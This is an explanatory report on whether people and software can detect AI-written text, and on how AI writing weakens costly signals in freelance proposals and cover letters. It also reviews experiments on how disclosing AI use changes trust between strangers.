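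Figures about bot traffic can mislead readers about how much writing is synthetic, because a program that requests a page doesn't necessarily write anything. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that bots accounted for 61.9% of search requests in August 2026.

Newer tools can at least separate a writer's ideas from their wording. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could tell who supplied a document's ideas and, separately, who wrote its prose. When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the text, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited the ideas to a person 99% of the time. Someone looking for a flat could use such a tool to recognize an owner who only wanted help with English. It would not reveal whether the flat existed, because a person can also supply the ideas for a fraudulent listing.

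### Whether readers can tell

Unaided readers are bad at identifying synthetic text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) took six real posts from before 2020 and had two language models rewrite them. Each of the 214 participants rated one original and three rewritten posts without knowing that AI was involved. They then saw the same posts again and judged whether a person had written each one without AI.

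Participants correctly judged whether a post was human or AI-written 49% of the time. Since AI had rewritten three of every four posts, always answering "AI" would have been right 75% of the time, and always answering "human" only 25%. The score was therefore low partly because participants assumed a human author when they were unsure, which the paper also reports. They found rewritten posts easier to spot when the model had received more detailed instructions.

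These were people's own posts after a rewrite, which may be harder to recognize than text that AI wrote from scratch. But Joos and colleagues cite six experiments by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which over 4,600 participants also couldn't reliably identify self-presentations that AI had generated for professional, hospitality and dating sites. A host's profile on a hospitality site is close to what the flat hunter has to judge.

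Experience seems to help readers detect AI text. People who frequently use ChatGPT do so accurately, according to a 2025 paper by Jenna Russell and colleagues that *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites. Groups may also do better than individuals. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members vote on whether a post shows AI-made or authentic media. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) found that the average verdict leaned 74% towards AI for AI-made items and 37% for real ones. The members were judging media in general and had come to the forum to look for fakes, so they may do less well with an ordinary message.

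Software now detects AI-generated text far better than unaided people do. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, tested detection software on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram's detector each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, and each wrongly flagged at most one of 9,687 human documents. Chatbots have improved quickly at this task. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, classified only 55% of texts correctly, little better than chance, while Claude Fable 5.2 classified 94% correctly. Any reader with access to a current chatbot can now ask it whether AI wrote a long message.

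Short messages are harder to judge than the documents in that test, which averaged 751 words. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines could distinguish fake product reviews from real ones, and only a tenth of the real Amazon reviews it sampled were longer than 60 words. Newer models might do better on such reviews, but a landlord's three-sentence reply gives any detector little text to analyze.

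### What readers believe

In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults, 37% said it was difficult to know whether information they encountered about the midterm elections was true. Only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. These questions concern accuracy rather than authorship, so the answers are at best indirect evidence of how much writing people think is synthetic or how well they think they can spot it.

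Those beliefs matter because a reader who can't tell from the text whether AI wrote it must rely on them. Suppose AI writes 10% of advertisers' replies, but a flat hunter believes it writes half. If the wording gives no clue, the flat hunter will give each reply a 50% chance of being synthetic, although people wrote 90% of them.

A weak clue makes the starting belief no less important. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability,

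odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the clue.

Suppose polish is twice as common in synthetic replies as in human ones, and two readers reason equally well about the same polished reply. The first starts from the correct estimate that 10% of replies are synthetic, so the odds that this one is synthetic rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. The second starts from an estimate of 50%, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%.

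Readers also get little chance to correct a mistaken belief about AI writing. Someone who pays a deposit eventually finds out whether the flat exists, but rarely finds out who wrote the advertiser's reply. A headline about LinkedIn posts could therefore have a lasting effect on what people expect on Reddit, where the share of synthetic posts is far lower. *The impact of generative AI on social media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 680 Americans, found that some AI writing tools led people to write more but made the whole discussion seem less authentic.

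People who look for AI may start to see it where there is none. Members of r/RealOrAI became more suspicious over time without becoming much better at telling real from fake. The forum's average verdict on AI-made items moved towards "AI" by 1.6 percentage points a month. Its average verdict on real items moved the same way by 1.3 points a month, though that trend was not statistically significant by itself. The odds that the forum would misjudge a real item did rise significantly, by about 16% a month.

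The LinkedIn readers, by contrast, found the rewritten posts as trustworthy as the originals when they first rated them, before anyone had mentioned AI. Even when the experimenters later asked who had written the posts, readers who were unsure tended to assume a human had. Synthetic text may therefore spread widely without making ordinary readers suspicious, as long as nothing gives them a reason to wonder about it.

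## Why cheaper writing says less about the writer

Readers can learn something about a sender from a good letter only if other kinds of sender would have found it harder to write. Economists call such a letter a costly signal, an action that reveals a hidden quality because it is easier for people who have the quality than for people who lack it. Language models make good letters easy for nearly everyone to write, so readers should learn less from them, and employers on a large freelancing site do seem to have learned less. But readers who learn less about writers don't necessarily trust them less, and in a large 2026 experiment they trusted AI-assisted writers more.

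### Spence's model

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, using education as his example. A degree in a subject that a graduate will never use can still show an employer that the graduate is clever. The same reasoning applies to letters. Suppose a reader gives something worth 2, such as a job or a viewing, to anyone who sends a good enough letter. Each unit of effort costs an able writer 1 and any other writer 3. If a good enough letter takes *e* units of effort, then

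able writer's gain = 2 − *e*

other writer's gain = 2 − 3*e*.

Able writers gain by writing if the required effort, *e*, is below 2, and other writers lose by it if *e* is above 2/3. Only able writers therefore write when *e* is between 2/3 and 2. At *e* = 1, for instance, an able writer gains 1 overall, while another writer would lose 1. The reader can then infer ability from the letter even if its contents are useless.

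Now suppose AI lets every applicant write a letter with no effort. Everyone gains 2 by sending one, so everyone does, and the letters no longer help a reader tell applicants apart. A reader who understands this relies on what they already believed about applicants in general.

Making writing easier doesn't always destroy the signal. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) point out in *Undermining Mental Proof* that some difference between the groups would remain if AI merely halved both costs. In the example, the costs would fall to 0.5 and 1.5, and the separating range would rise to between 4/3 and 4. A one-unit letter would no longer work, because less able writers would gain 0.5 by sending it. A more demanding letter would still work. The size of the reward matters too. A one-unit letter originally deterred less able writers from applying for anything worth less than 3, but after the halving it would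 deter them only if the reward were worth less than 1.5.

Losing a signal can also save effort. The able writer in the example spends one unit of effort on a letter whose only purpose is to prove ability. If half of all writers are able, and the reader gives everyone the average reward of 1 without asking for a letter, able writers still net 1 and the others now get 1 instead of nothing. The harm comes from choices the reader makes with less information, such as hiring the wrong person or paying a deposit to a swindler.

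The mention of the noisy tram used to be a modest signal of this kind for the flat hunter. An owner who lives beside the line can mention it without thinking, but a swindler abroad had to invent a convincing flat, describe it in good English and adapt the story to each enquiry. A chatbot can now do that for hundreds of enquiries.

### Job proposals before and after ChatGPT

Some of the best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers advertise small jobs and workers around the world apply with a price and a short written proposal. According to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. Almost all the applicants are strangers to them.

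Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. To measure how closely workers tailored their proposals to the job, they had a language model score proposals 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details, understood the goal and avoided boilerplate. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, and a proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no marks for tailoring. The total ran from 0 to 18. In a small sample, the model's marks differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' marks differed from each other.

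Before ChatGPT, the score behaved like a costly signal. When the same worker spent longer on an application, the proposal tended to score higher, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average worker took only about a minute and a half to read the advertisement and apply.

Galdin and Silbert expressed the value of a better proposal as a price. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as asking for about $26 less, on jobs that mostly paid between $30 and $250. These are the main changes they observed:

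| Observed on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as a one-standard-deviation better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Increase in the chance of being hired for 3 extra points | 30–40% | about 10% |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star completion per extra point, among hired workers | 1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

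Most of the later figures cover applications made after March 2024. The 10% figure covers those made from April 2023, when the site introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, and those that workers spent more time on scored lower.

The dollar value fell by 42% rather than to zero, so employers still gave tailoring some weight after it had stopped predicting good work. They may have been slow to adjust. But a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, which could have changed how carefully employers read them.

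These observations don't show how able the hired workers were, or separate the loss of the signal from other effects of AI, such as making weak programmers more productive. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market, fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT, and simulated what would happen if proposals gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, but total surplus, the combined gain of workers and employers, fell by only 1%.

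The total loss was small partly because employers paid lower wages, which roughly made up for hiring weaker workers, and partly because workers saved the effort of writing. But able workers tended to need higher pay, so they did badly once employers gave more weight to price. If the most able workers had also been the cheapest, employers would have picked many of them anyway. Ratings and other visible characteristics were little help because they explained only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability.

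The 19% and 14% apply to an extreme case, since real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024. But the 1% loss may be a poor guide to losses elsewhere. Freelancer.com handles payments and offers to settle disputes, so a bad choice there usually costs an employer less than a lost deposit costs a renter.

### A discount for everyone

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.5 million applications on the same site between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring more crudely, by how many distinctive words a proposal shared with the job advertisement, but also found that the signal had weakened. After the site introduced its AI tool, the link between tailoring and being contacted by an employer fell by 51%, and the link between tailoring and getting a job offer fell by 79%. Employers relied slightly more on workers' past reviews when deciding whom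 to contact.

Workers had used the tool for only 17% of applications. Some may have used ChatGPT as well, but the result suggests that AI can make a whole channel less informative long before most people in it use AI. Cui and colleagues' model explains why. An employer who can't tell which proposals involved AI has to mark all of them down:

discount = improvement from using AI × probability that this writer used it.

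Suppose AI improves a proposal by 2 points and the employer thinks there is a 40% chance that a worker used it. The employer subtracts the expected boost of 0.8 points from each proposal. A worker who used AI still gains 1.2 points, while one who wrote unaided loses 0.8. Because the penalty depends on the employer's belief, exaggerated reports of how many people use AI could hurt unaided writers even where few people use it.

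At first, using the tool raised an individual worker's chance of a callback by an estimated 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7%, though this estimate was only weakly significant. The benefit faded after about two months, even though the proposals stayed just as well tailored. Employers may have learned to recognize AI proposals or to discount polished ones.

### Cover letters for full-time jobs

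Freelance coding is an unusual market, and a cover letter for a permanent job has to show more than that the applicant read the advertisement carefully. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran two experiments on such letters for *Labor market signals*, which the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted in February 2026. In the first, 137 students at two Dutch universities each wrote a letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. A randomly chosen half were allowed to use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing about the experiment.

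ChatGPT improved the students' letters by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and by more among the weakest. This result was only weakly significant. ChatGPT didn't noticeably raise the students' chances of an interview. Recruiters cared most about clarity and the passage explaining why the student wanted the job, but ChatGPT didn't significantly improve either. It removed more than a third of the language errors but used longer words. Its clearest improvements were to the introductions and closings, which mattered less to recruiters.

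So the letters seem to have kept some of their value where they depended on facts about the writer. That may no longer be true, because the students used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the chatbots of 2026. The experiment also included only 137 students, so it could have missed a modest effect on interviews.

In the second experiment, 401 recruiters found online read letters from the first. Some were told that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters, but not which ones, and they guessed which correctly 49% of the time. Since they couldn't tell the letters apart, they could only discount every letter or none. Abbas Nejad and colleagues then used a model to estimate the loss from the resulting poorer matches between graduates and firms, which came to as much as 0.8%. That is close to Galdin and Silbert's 1%, although both figures are simulated.

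### From ability to goodwill

The flat hunter cares more about whether the owner means well than about how well the owner writes. Wojtowicz and DeDeo extend Spence's reasoning to such cases with the idea of mental proof, an observable action that certifies a fact about someone's mind, such as an intention or a value. Mental proof matters most when people have a reason to lie and no reputation or court to keep them honest.

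A message can show goodwill even if writing it takes everyone the same effort, because people differ in how much they want the result. Suppose a thoughtful apology takes 3 units of effort. Someone who values the friendship gains 5 from being forgiven, while someone who only wants to end an awkward silence gains 1. Only the first person will write it. This holds for any effort between 1 and 5, so if AI lowers the effort to 2, the apology still shows who cares. If the effort falls below 1, both people send the apology and the friend can't tell them apart. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* makes a similar point about older technology: a handwritten apology is more credible than a text message because it takes more effort and is harder to fake.

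That 2025 paper adds that signals are more credible when readers can verify them, and readers can't easily check who composed a typed apology.

An apology also works as what Wojtowicz and DeDeo call a proof of knowledge. Someone who describes exactly what they did, whom it hurt and why it was wrong has probably thought it through, and so may be less likely to do it again. A chatbot can produce a plausible account from a two-line description, so the friend has weaker evidence that the sender cares and that the sender understands.

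Hardin's reason for trusting someone is that they want the relationship to continue. A writer's effort is also evidence of this if it is worthwhile only when the relationship lasts. Owners used to show some interest in a tenant by answering every question in an enquiry at length, but a generated reply can now look just as attentive.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the greatest harm to fall on people with no other way to establish credibility. Their example is a student in a country without a working accreditation system, who could once win a professor's attention with a thoughtful email. A student from a well-known university can point to the university instead.

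Their paper is theoretical and reports no measurements. They predict what well-informed readers should conclude, but they expect naive readers, who don't realize how easily a machine can imitate sincere opinions, to take the imitations at face value. These readers should start to discount sincere opinions as well only once the trick becomes common knowledge.

### Readers who trusted AI-assisted writers more

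Readers in one large set of experiments behaved much like the naive readers in that prediction. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the writer could edit. Writers changed the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs, with no mention of AI.

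Readers found the AI-assisted writers more confident, better informed and somewhat friendlier. But Röttger and colleagues compared these impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves and found that AI made the impressions less accurate. AI also made most impressions more alike from one writer to the next, so readers learned less about each individual.

In June 2026, the team had 802 new readers play a trust game in which each could send up to 20p to the author of a paragraph. Readers sent AI-assisted authors 1.56p more on average. The difference was 2.49p for paragraphs where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and 0.58p where it had changed that impression little.

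The same people wrote the assisted and unassisted paragraphs, so the extra trust can't have reflected better character. The game measured trust but not trustworthiness, because the experimenters, rather than the writers, set the return at one and a half times whatever readers had sent. The result also comes from political writing by British adults, with only pennies at stake. Even so, it counts against the idea that synthetic text by itself makes strangers seem less trustworthy. So does the finding that LinkedIn readers considered rewritten posts as trustworthy as the originals.

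### How trust can rise while the signal decays

AI can increase readers' trust in writers by making them seem better. It can also make writing a less valuable signal by making it harder to distinguish one writer from another.

Suppose 60 honest and 40 dishonest strangers advertise flats. Before AI, 45 of the honest advertisers and 15 of the dishonest ones write well. Readers who pay deposits only to good writers pay 60 advertisers, of whom 75% are honest, and lose 15 deposits. Once every advertiser uses AI, all 100 write well, and readers who haven't noticed the change pay all of them. These readers trust more strangers than before, but only 60% of the advertisers they pay are honest, and they lose 40 deposits.

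Readers who realize that good writing no longer indicates honesty will estimate a 60% chance that each advertiser is honest. If they will risk a deposit only when that chance is at least 70%, they will pay no one. Although nobody has become less honest, the 45 honest owners who wrote well lose their tenants.

On Hardin's account, even readers who never suspect AI would come to trust less, because 60% of their outcomes are now good, down from 75%. Poor writing used to help them avoid some of the swindlers, but it no longer does.

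All of this assumes that, before AI, people who wrote well were more likely to be honest. The Freelancer.com data support a similar link between effort and finishing a job well, but Röttger and colleagues could not test whether people who wrote polished political paragraphs were more honest. If they weren't, readers were already wrong to treat good writing as a sign of honesty, and AI has only strengthened that mistake.

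How long readers keep trusting good prose probably depends on how quickly they find out whether it misled them. Employers on Freelancer.com began to give less weight to tailored proposals within months of ChatGPT's release, and many of them could compare what a worker had promised with the finished job. Most people rent a flat only once every few years, so they may keep trusting good prose for much longer.

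### People who write poorly or in a second language

Weak writers gained most from AI in all three studies that compared them with strong ones. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that the best writers' proposals improved 27% less than the worst writers'. Among the Dutch students, ChatGPT raised the total grade by 0.32 standard deviations near the bottom of the range. In the British experiment, AI made writers seem 18 points more confident on a 100-point scale if their own writing seemed unconfident, but under 3 points more if it already seemed confident. It also roughly quadrupled the odds that readers would take the writer for a native English speaker.

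Whether this also helps readers depends on why the writing was weak. In Spence's example, difficulty producing the signal indicates low ability. But an excellent programmer may find a letter just as hard to write because English is their third language, and a reader who relies on the letter will wrongly reject them. AI that corrects the English removes an obstacle that had nothing to do with programming. The honest flat owner with poor English benefits in the same way, and so does the tenant who would otherwise have ignored the reply.

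Cui and colleagues describe an experiment by Emma Wiles and colleagues that supports this view. A tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar helped workers on another freelancing site get hired, and employers were no less satisfied with them. The experiment ran in 2021, before ChatGPT, and Abbas Nejad and colleagues note that most of the job-seekers did not speak English as a first language. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, Galdin and Silbert found that employers valued tailoring but gave no detectable weight to the group of criteria that included clear English, so AI there was mainly replacing evidence that the worker had thought about the job.

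Correcting someone's language therefore seems mostly beneficial, while generating the thought behind a message leaves readers with less information. But the same people may experience both effects. The student writing to a distant professor gets fluent English from a chatbot, but so does every other student, and a thoughtful email no longer stands out. Newcomers to Freelancer.com face a similar problem if employers turn to past reviews, which newcomers don't yet have. And people who write in a second language can count on benefiting from better English only as long as readers don't penalize them for using AI.

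## How readers judge people they know or suspect of using AI

Readers think less of people for using AI, sometimes much less, but mainly when someone tells them that AI wrote the message. Otherwise, most seem to assume that a person wrote it. This drop in opinion, called the disclosure penalty, is therefore easy to produce in an experiment but probably much rarer in everyday correspondence.

### Early experiments

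The first evidence came in 2019, before ChatGPT, when Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people real Airbnb profiles and labelled some of the hosts as users of an AI writing assistant. The hosts had written all the profiles themselves, but readers rated the labelled hosts less trustworthy, as Joos and colleagues recount.

The penalty arises when readers believe that AI wrote some profiles and people wrote the rest, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon customers who suspect that AI wrote a book. Researchers call this the Replicant Effect. Rental sites in 2026 probably have both kinds, so the flat hunter has reason to wonder which advertisers wrote their own replies.

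Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) studied "smart replies", the short ready-made responses that messaging apps suggest. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* cites their work as finding that the suggestions brought more positive language into conversations, but that people thought worse of a partner they believed was using them. In both early studies, people judged others more harshly because they believed those others had used AI, whatever the text was like.

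### How large the penalty is

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona have since run 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that knowing about AI use reduced trust in all of them. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when it disclosed AI use in its advertisements, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Trust also fell when people disclosed that they had used AI only to proofread or that a person had checked the work. It fell most when someone else exposed the AI use.

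Few of these cases resemble a message between strangers. An experiment by Schilke and Reimann in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* comes closer. Its 94 participants imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. The half who saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him 0.46 standard deviations less than the other half did. Because there were so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from trivial to large.

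Readers' opinions of an author also depend on how much they are told AI contributed to the text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan rate the author of a text, told them that AI had generated or edited between 0 and 100 percent of it, and asked them to rate the author again. AI had written every text. Across 990 evaluations, opinions of the author fell further as the stated percentage rose.

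Trustworthiness ratings fell further for personal messages, such as a letter of thanks or encouragement to a friend in hospital, than for factual descriptions, such as an encyclopedia entry. The difference was about 2 points on Nakano and colleagues' scale, which ran from −18 to 18. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology letter after learning that AI had contributed 10% of it. But the most common reason participants gave for their second rating, in 183 of 929 comments, was that the author had used AI appropriately. Most of those comments concerned texts with a stated AI share below half.

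This design may exaggerate the penalty. Readers who rate an author, learn that the author used AI and immediately rate the author again can guess what the researchers are looking for. They also learn about the AI use after forming an impression, which makes it feel more like the author was caught than like the author admitted it.

Readers seem to partly forgive the use of AI for help with grammar, which matters to people who write in a second language. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* describes an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which readers found an AI-assisted apology less sincere and were less willing to forgive, but the effect was weaker if the sender had used AI only to translate or correct the text. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, admitting to using AI even for proofreading reduced trust somewhat. A landlord with poor English who discloses that a chatbot fixed the grammar will therefore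 probably lose a little trust, but that may still be better than sending a reply the tenant can't understand.

Familiarity with AI may reduce the penalty for using it. Nakano and colleagues found smaller penalties among participants who scored higher on AI literacy, while Schilke and Reimann still found a penalty among people who used AI often. Both could be right, since a penalty can shrink without disappearing. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found the reverse of a penalty among machine-learning experts, who trusted research summaries more and rated them higher when they knew how a language model had been involved. Many of these experts favoured disclosure on principle, and a research summary is not a personal message, so the result is weak evidence of how tenants and landlords would react.

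Schilke and Reimann suggest that the penalty will fade as AI use becomes routine. In their account, people first see AI use as unusual, which makes them question the sender's commitment and authenticity. Their data fit that sequence, but participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so the order is still an assumption.

### Weaker evidence or evidence of bad character

A reader who learns that AI wrote a friendly message might conclude that the sender is cold and calculating, or might just stop treating the message as evidence of warmth. Only the first reaction would give much support to the argument that synthetic text erodes trust between strangers.

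In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested both friendly and unfriendly messages to separate two possible reactions to a label disclosing AI use. If readers hold AI use against the sender, the label should lower their opinion of the sender whatever the message. If they only treat the message as weaker evidence of what the sender is like, the label should make the sender of a friendly message seem less warm and the sender of an unfriendly one seem less cold.

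In their first study, 119 people read a text message from a friend called John that either apologized to them or blamed them for a failed event. For some, a label added that John had written parts of it with the help of AI. They rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person, and then a cold person, would be to communicate in this way. Khadpe and colleagues turned the answers into a score:

score = rating for a warm person / (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person).

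If someone gives 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the message gives no information about whether John is warm or cold. The apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. The blame averaged 0.39 without the label and 0.50 with it, but this change was not statistically significant.

A second study with 280 people measured warmth directly on a scale from 1 to 7:

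| Message from John | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The AI label lowered ratings of John's warmth only when he was being nice. The ratings rose slightly when he bragged or blamed, but not significantly, and with about 35 people in each group the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Still, if readers judged AI users more harshly in general, those two ratings should have fallen, and there is no sign that they did. When Khadpe and colleagues asked why John had used AI, people mostly said he had needed help finding the right words. Only 9 of 145 coded reasons questioned his regard for the other person.

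Schilke and Reimann's experiment seems to contradict this, because the label reduced trust even though the message was a dismissal letter, which is hardly friendly. But the two papers measured different things. Schilke and Reimann asked, for example, whether participants would be comfortable giving the director a task that was critical to them, which depends partly on ability. Khadpe and colleagues found that the label also reduced John's apparent competence, from 4.70 to 4.09 on average across all four messages.

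Learning that AI wrote the owner's courteous reply would therefore mostly remove a reason for the flat hunter to think well of the owner. The flat hunter would fall back on what they already expected of strangers.

### Readers who don't know who wrote the message

All these experiments told people about the AI. *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar of the University of Michigan, tested what happens when people aren't told. Its 647 American participants imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the version, Alex was a friend saying thank you, a colleague giving feedback, or a stranger applying for a job as a nanny or a data analyst. ChatGPT had written all the emails, with light editing.

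Zhu and Molnar randomly assigned participants to four groups. They told one group that Alex had written every word, another that a chatbot had generated the whole message, and a third that either could be true. They told the fourth group nothing about AI, which is how most messages arrive in real life. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness, and the researchers combined the ratings into a single standardized score.

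Their prediction for uncertain readers is a weighted average. Let *I*(human) be a reader's impression of someone known to have written the message, *I*(AI) the impression of someone known to have used AI, and *p* the probability that the reader assigns to AI. Then

impression under uncertainty = (1 − *p*) × *I*(human) + *p* × *I*(AI).

Suppose flat hunters would rate an owner 8 out of 10 for a reply the owner wrote and 4 for the same reply from a chatbot. A flat hunter who thinks there is a 25% chance that a chatbot wrote the reply should give 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7, and one who thinks the chance is 50% should give 6. Both would deduct 4 points if they were certain a chatbot wrote it, but at these levels of suspicion the first should deduct 1 point and the second 2.

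The formula also works in reverse. If researchers know the two extreme ratings, they can infer how much suspicion lies behind any rating in between:

*p* = (*I*(human) − observed impression) / (*I*(human) − *I*(AI)).

A reader who gives the owner 7.6 is behaving as if the chance of AI were (8 − 7.6) / (8 − 4), or 10%. These are the results for Alex:

| What readers knew | Average impression | Implied probability of AI |
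|---|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 | 0% by definition |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 | about zero |
| It could be either | 0.13 | 19% |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 | 100% by definition |

Readers who were told nothing about AI use rated Alex slightly higher than readers who knew that Alex had written the email. The formula therefore gives a probability of −3% that they assigned to AI use, but the difference from zero was well within chance. At the low end of the 95% confidence interval, their rating would be 0.08 below the other group's, which implies a probability of about 6%. So these readers rated Alex as if they thought AI use was very unlikely or had not considered it.

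The penalty for known AI use was 1.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 for the dismissal letter. One likely reason is that Zhu and Molnar described an extreme case, in which Alex hadn't changed a word of the chatbot's text. Readers called this Alex lazy and insincere, but their open-ended descriptions still contained nearly twice as many positive words as negative ones. Compared with the group who thought Alex had written the email, praise fell by more than criticism rose, which fits the finding that AI use mostly weakens favorable evidence.

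Readers were not more suspicious of strangers overall. Among readers who knew that an email might or might not have been written with AI, the implied probability of AI use was 24% for the nanny and 14% for the data analyst, both strangers, compared with 18% for the friend and 20% for the colleague. Only about 40 people in each group read each email, so the differences may be noise.

### Were these readers too trusting?

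Zhu and Molnar think so, and they point out that 46% of their participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But this figure doesn't measure the share of messages that AI writes. On average, participants had used AI for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days (16%), and they presumably wrote other messages unaided on those days. Many had also edited with AI, whereas Alex supposedly sent its raw output.

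If 16% is a fair guess for an email like Alex's, the right impression would be 0.39 − 0.16 × 1.33, or about 0.18. Readers who knew that a person or AI could have written it gave a similar score, 0.13. Readers who were told nothing gave 0.43, about a quarter of a point too high. By this estimate, people judged sensibly when they thought about AI, but went wrong when they didn't consider it. However, the figures come from November 2024, and people may use AI more for long, formal emails than for other messages.

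The implied probability may not reflect what people believe. Zhu and Molnar note that people might consider a false accusation worse than being fooled, and so give a sender the benefit of the doubt even when they think AI use is fairly likely. People may also prefer not to believe that those they care about send them generated messages. Participants estimated that 25% of their friends, relatives and colleagues used AI for messages every week, compared with 32% of Americans.

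The 2026 journal version adds a second experiment, which Zhu and Molnar ran seven months after the first with 654 new participants. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, describes the new material, which included a dating profile, a social media post about an internship, and text messages apologizing for a cancelled dinner. The pattern was the same as in the first experiment. Readers who heard nothing about AI assumed the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer. The disclosure penalty came entirely from readers' belief that AI users had made less effort and that their words reflected their feelings less accurately.

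Molnar writes in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day judged disclosed AI use slightly less harshly than others did, but were no more sceptical than anyone else when nobody mentioned AI. Evidently they didn't think of their own AI use when they read someone else's message.

### When money is at stake

People risk no money when they rate an imaginary Alex, so their ratings might not predict what they would do with a deposit. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues tested reactions to AI in five economic games with real payments. Of the 3,552 people in their online experiment, 2,905 played the games and 647 tried to tell human decisions from AI ones.

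In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still received the winnings. In the trust game, the sender could pass on either 2 units of money or nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned more by defecting whatever the other did, but both earned more if both cooperated than if both defected. In the stag hunt, cooperating paid best if the other player cooperated too. In the coordination game, two players earned a reward if they picked the same planet from a list of five. In the ultimatum game, one player proposed how to split 10 units of money, and if the other rejected the offer, both got nothing.

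| Decision | When a person decided for the partner | When ChatGPT decided for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: senders who passed on money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: players who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: players who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: players who chose the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
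| Ultimatum game: amount offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Dvorak and colleagues found that players trusted and cooperated less in every game when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for the other person. Players also became less trustworthy themselves, returning 8% less money in the trust game. The researchers link this to a questionnaire in which players said they cared less about equality when AI made the other person's decision, even though a real person would receive the money.

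Senders were right to trust ChatGPT less in the trust game, where it often returned little. But it always cooperated in the stag hunt, so players who held back for fear that it wouldn't gave up money.

None of this happened when AI use was hidden. Players could secretly let ChatGPT decide for them, and their partners had to choose without knowing whether they had. The partners behaved as they would towards a person. They almost certainly knew AI might be involved, because the instructions explained it and most of them expected others to delegate.

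This result is surprising under Zhu and Molnar's formula. Dvorak and colleagues combined all the games into an index of how much players' choices helped earnings. When delegation was open, the index was 0.71 towards people who decided for themselves and 0.63 towards people who delegated to ChatGPT. When delegation was hidden, players delegated 41% of decisions. If their partners had weighted the two reactions accordingly, the index would have been 0.59 × 0.71 + 0.41 × 0.63, or about 0.68. It was 0.71, the same as towards people who were known to have decided for themselves.

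Inattention can't explain that result, but players may have given their partners the benefit of the doubt. Holding back from a partner who might be human risks treating a person unfairly, and players may have found this harder to accept than being generous to a machine. The result suggests that even readers who know AI is common may continue to treat an unidentified sender as human.

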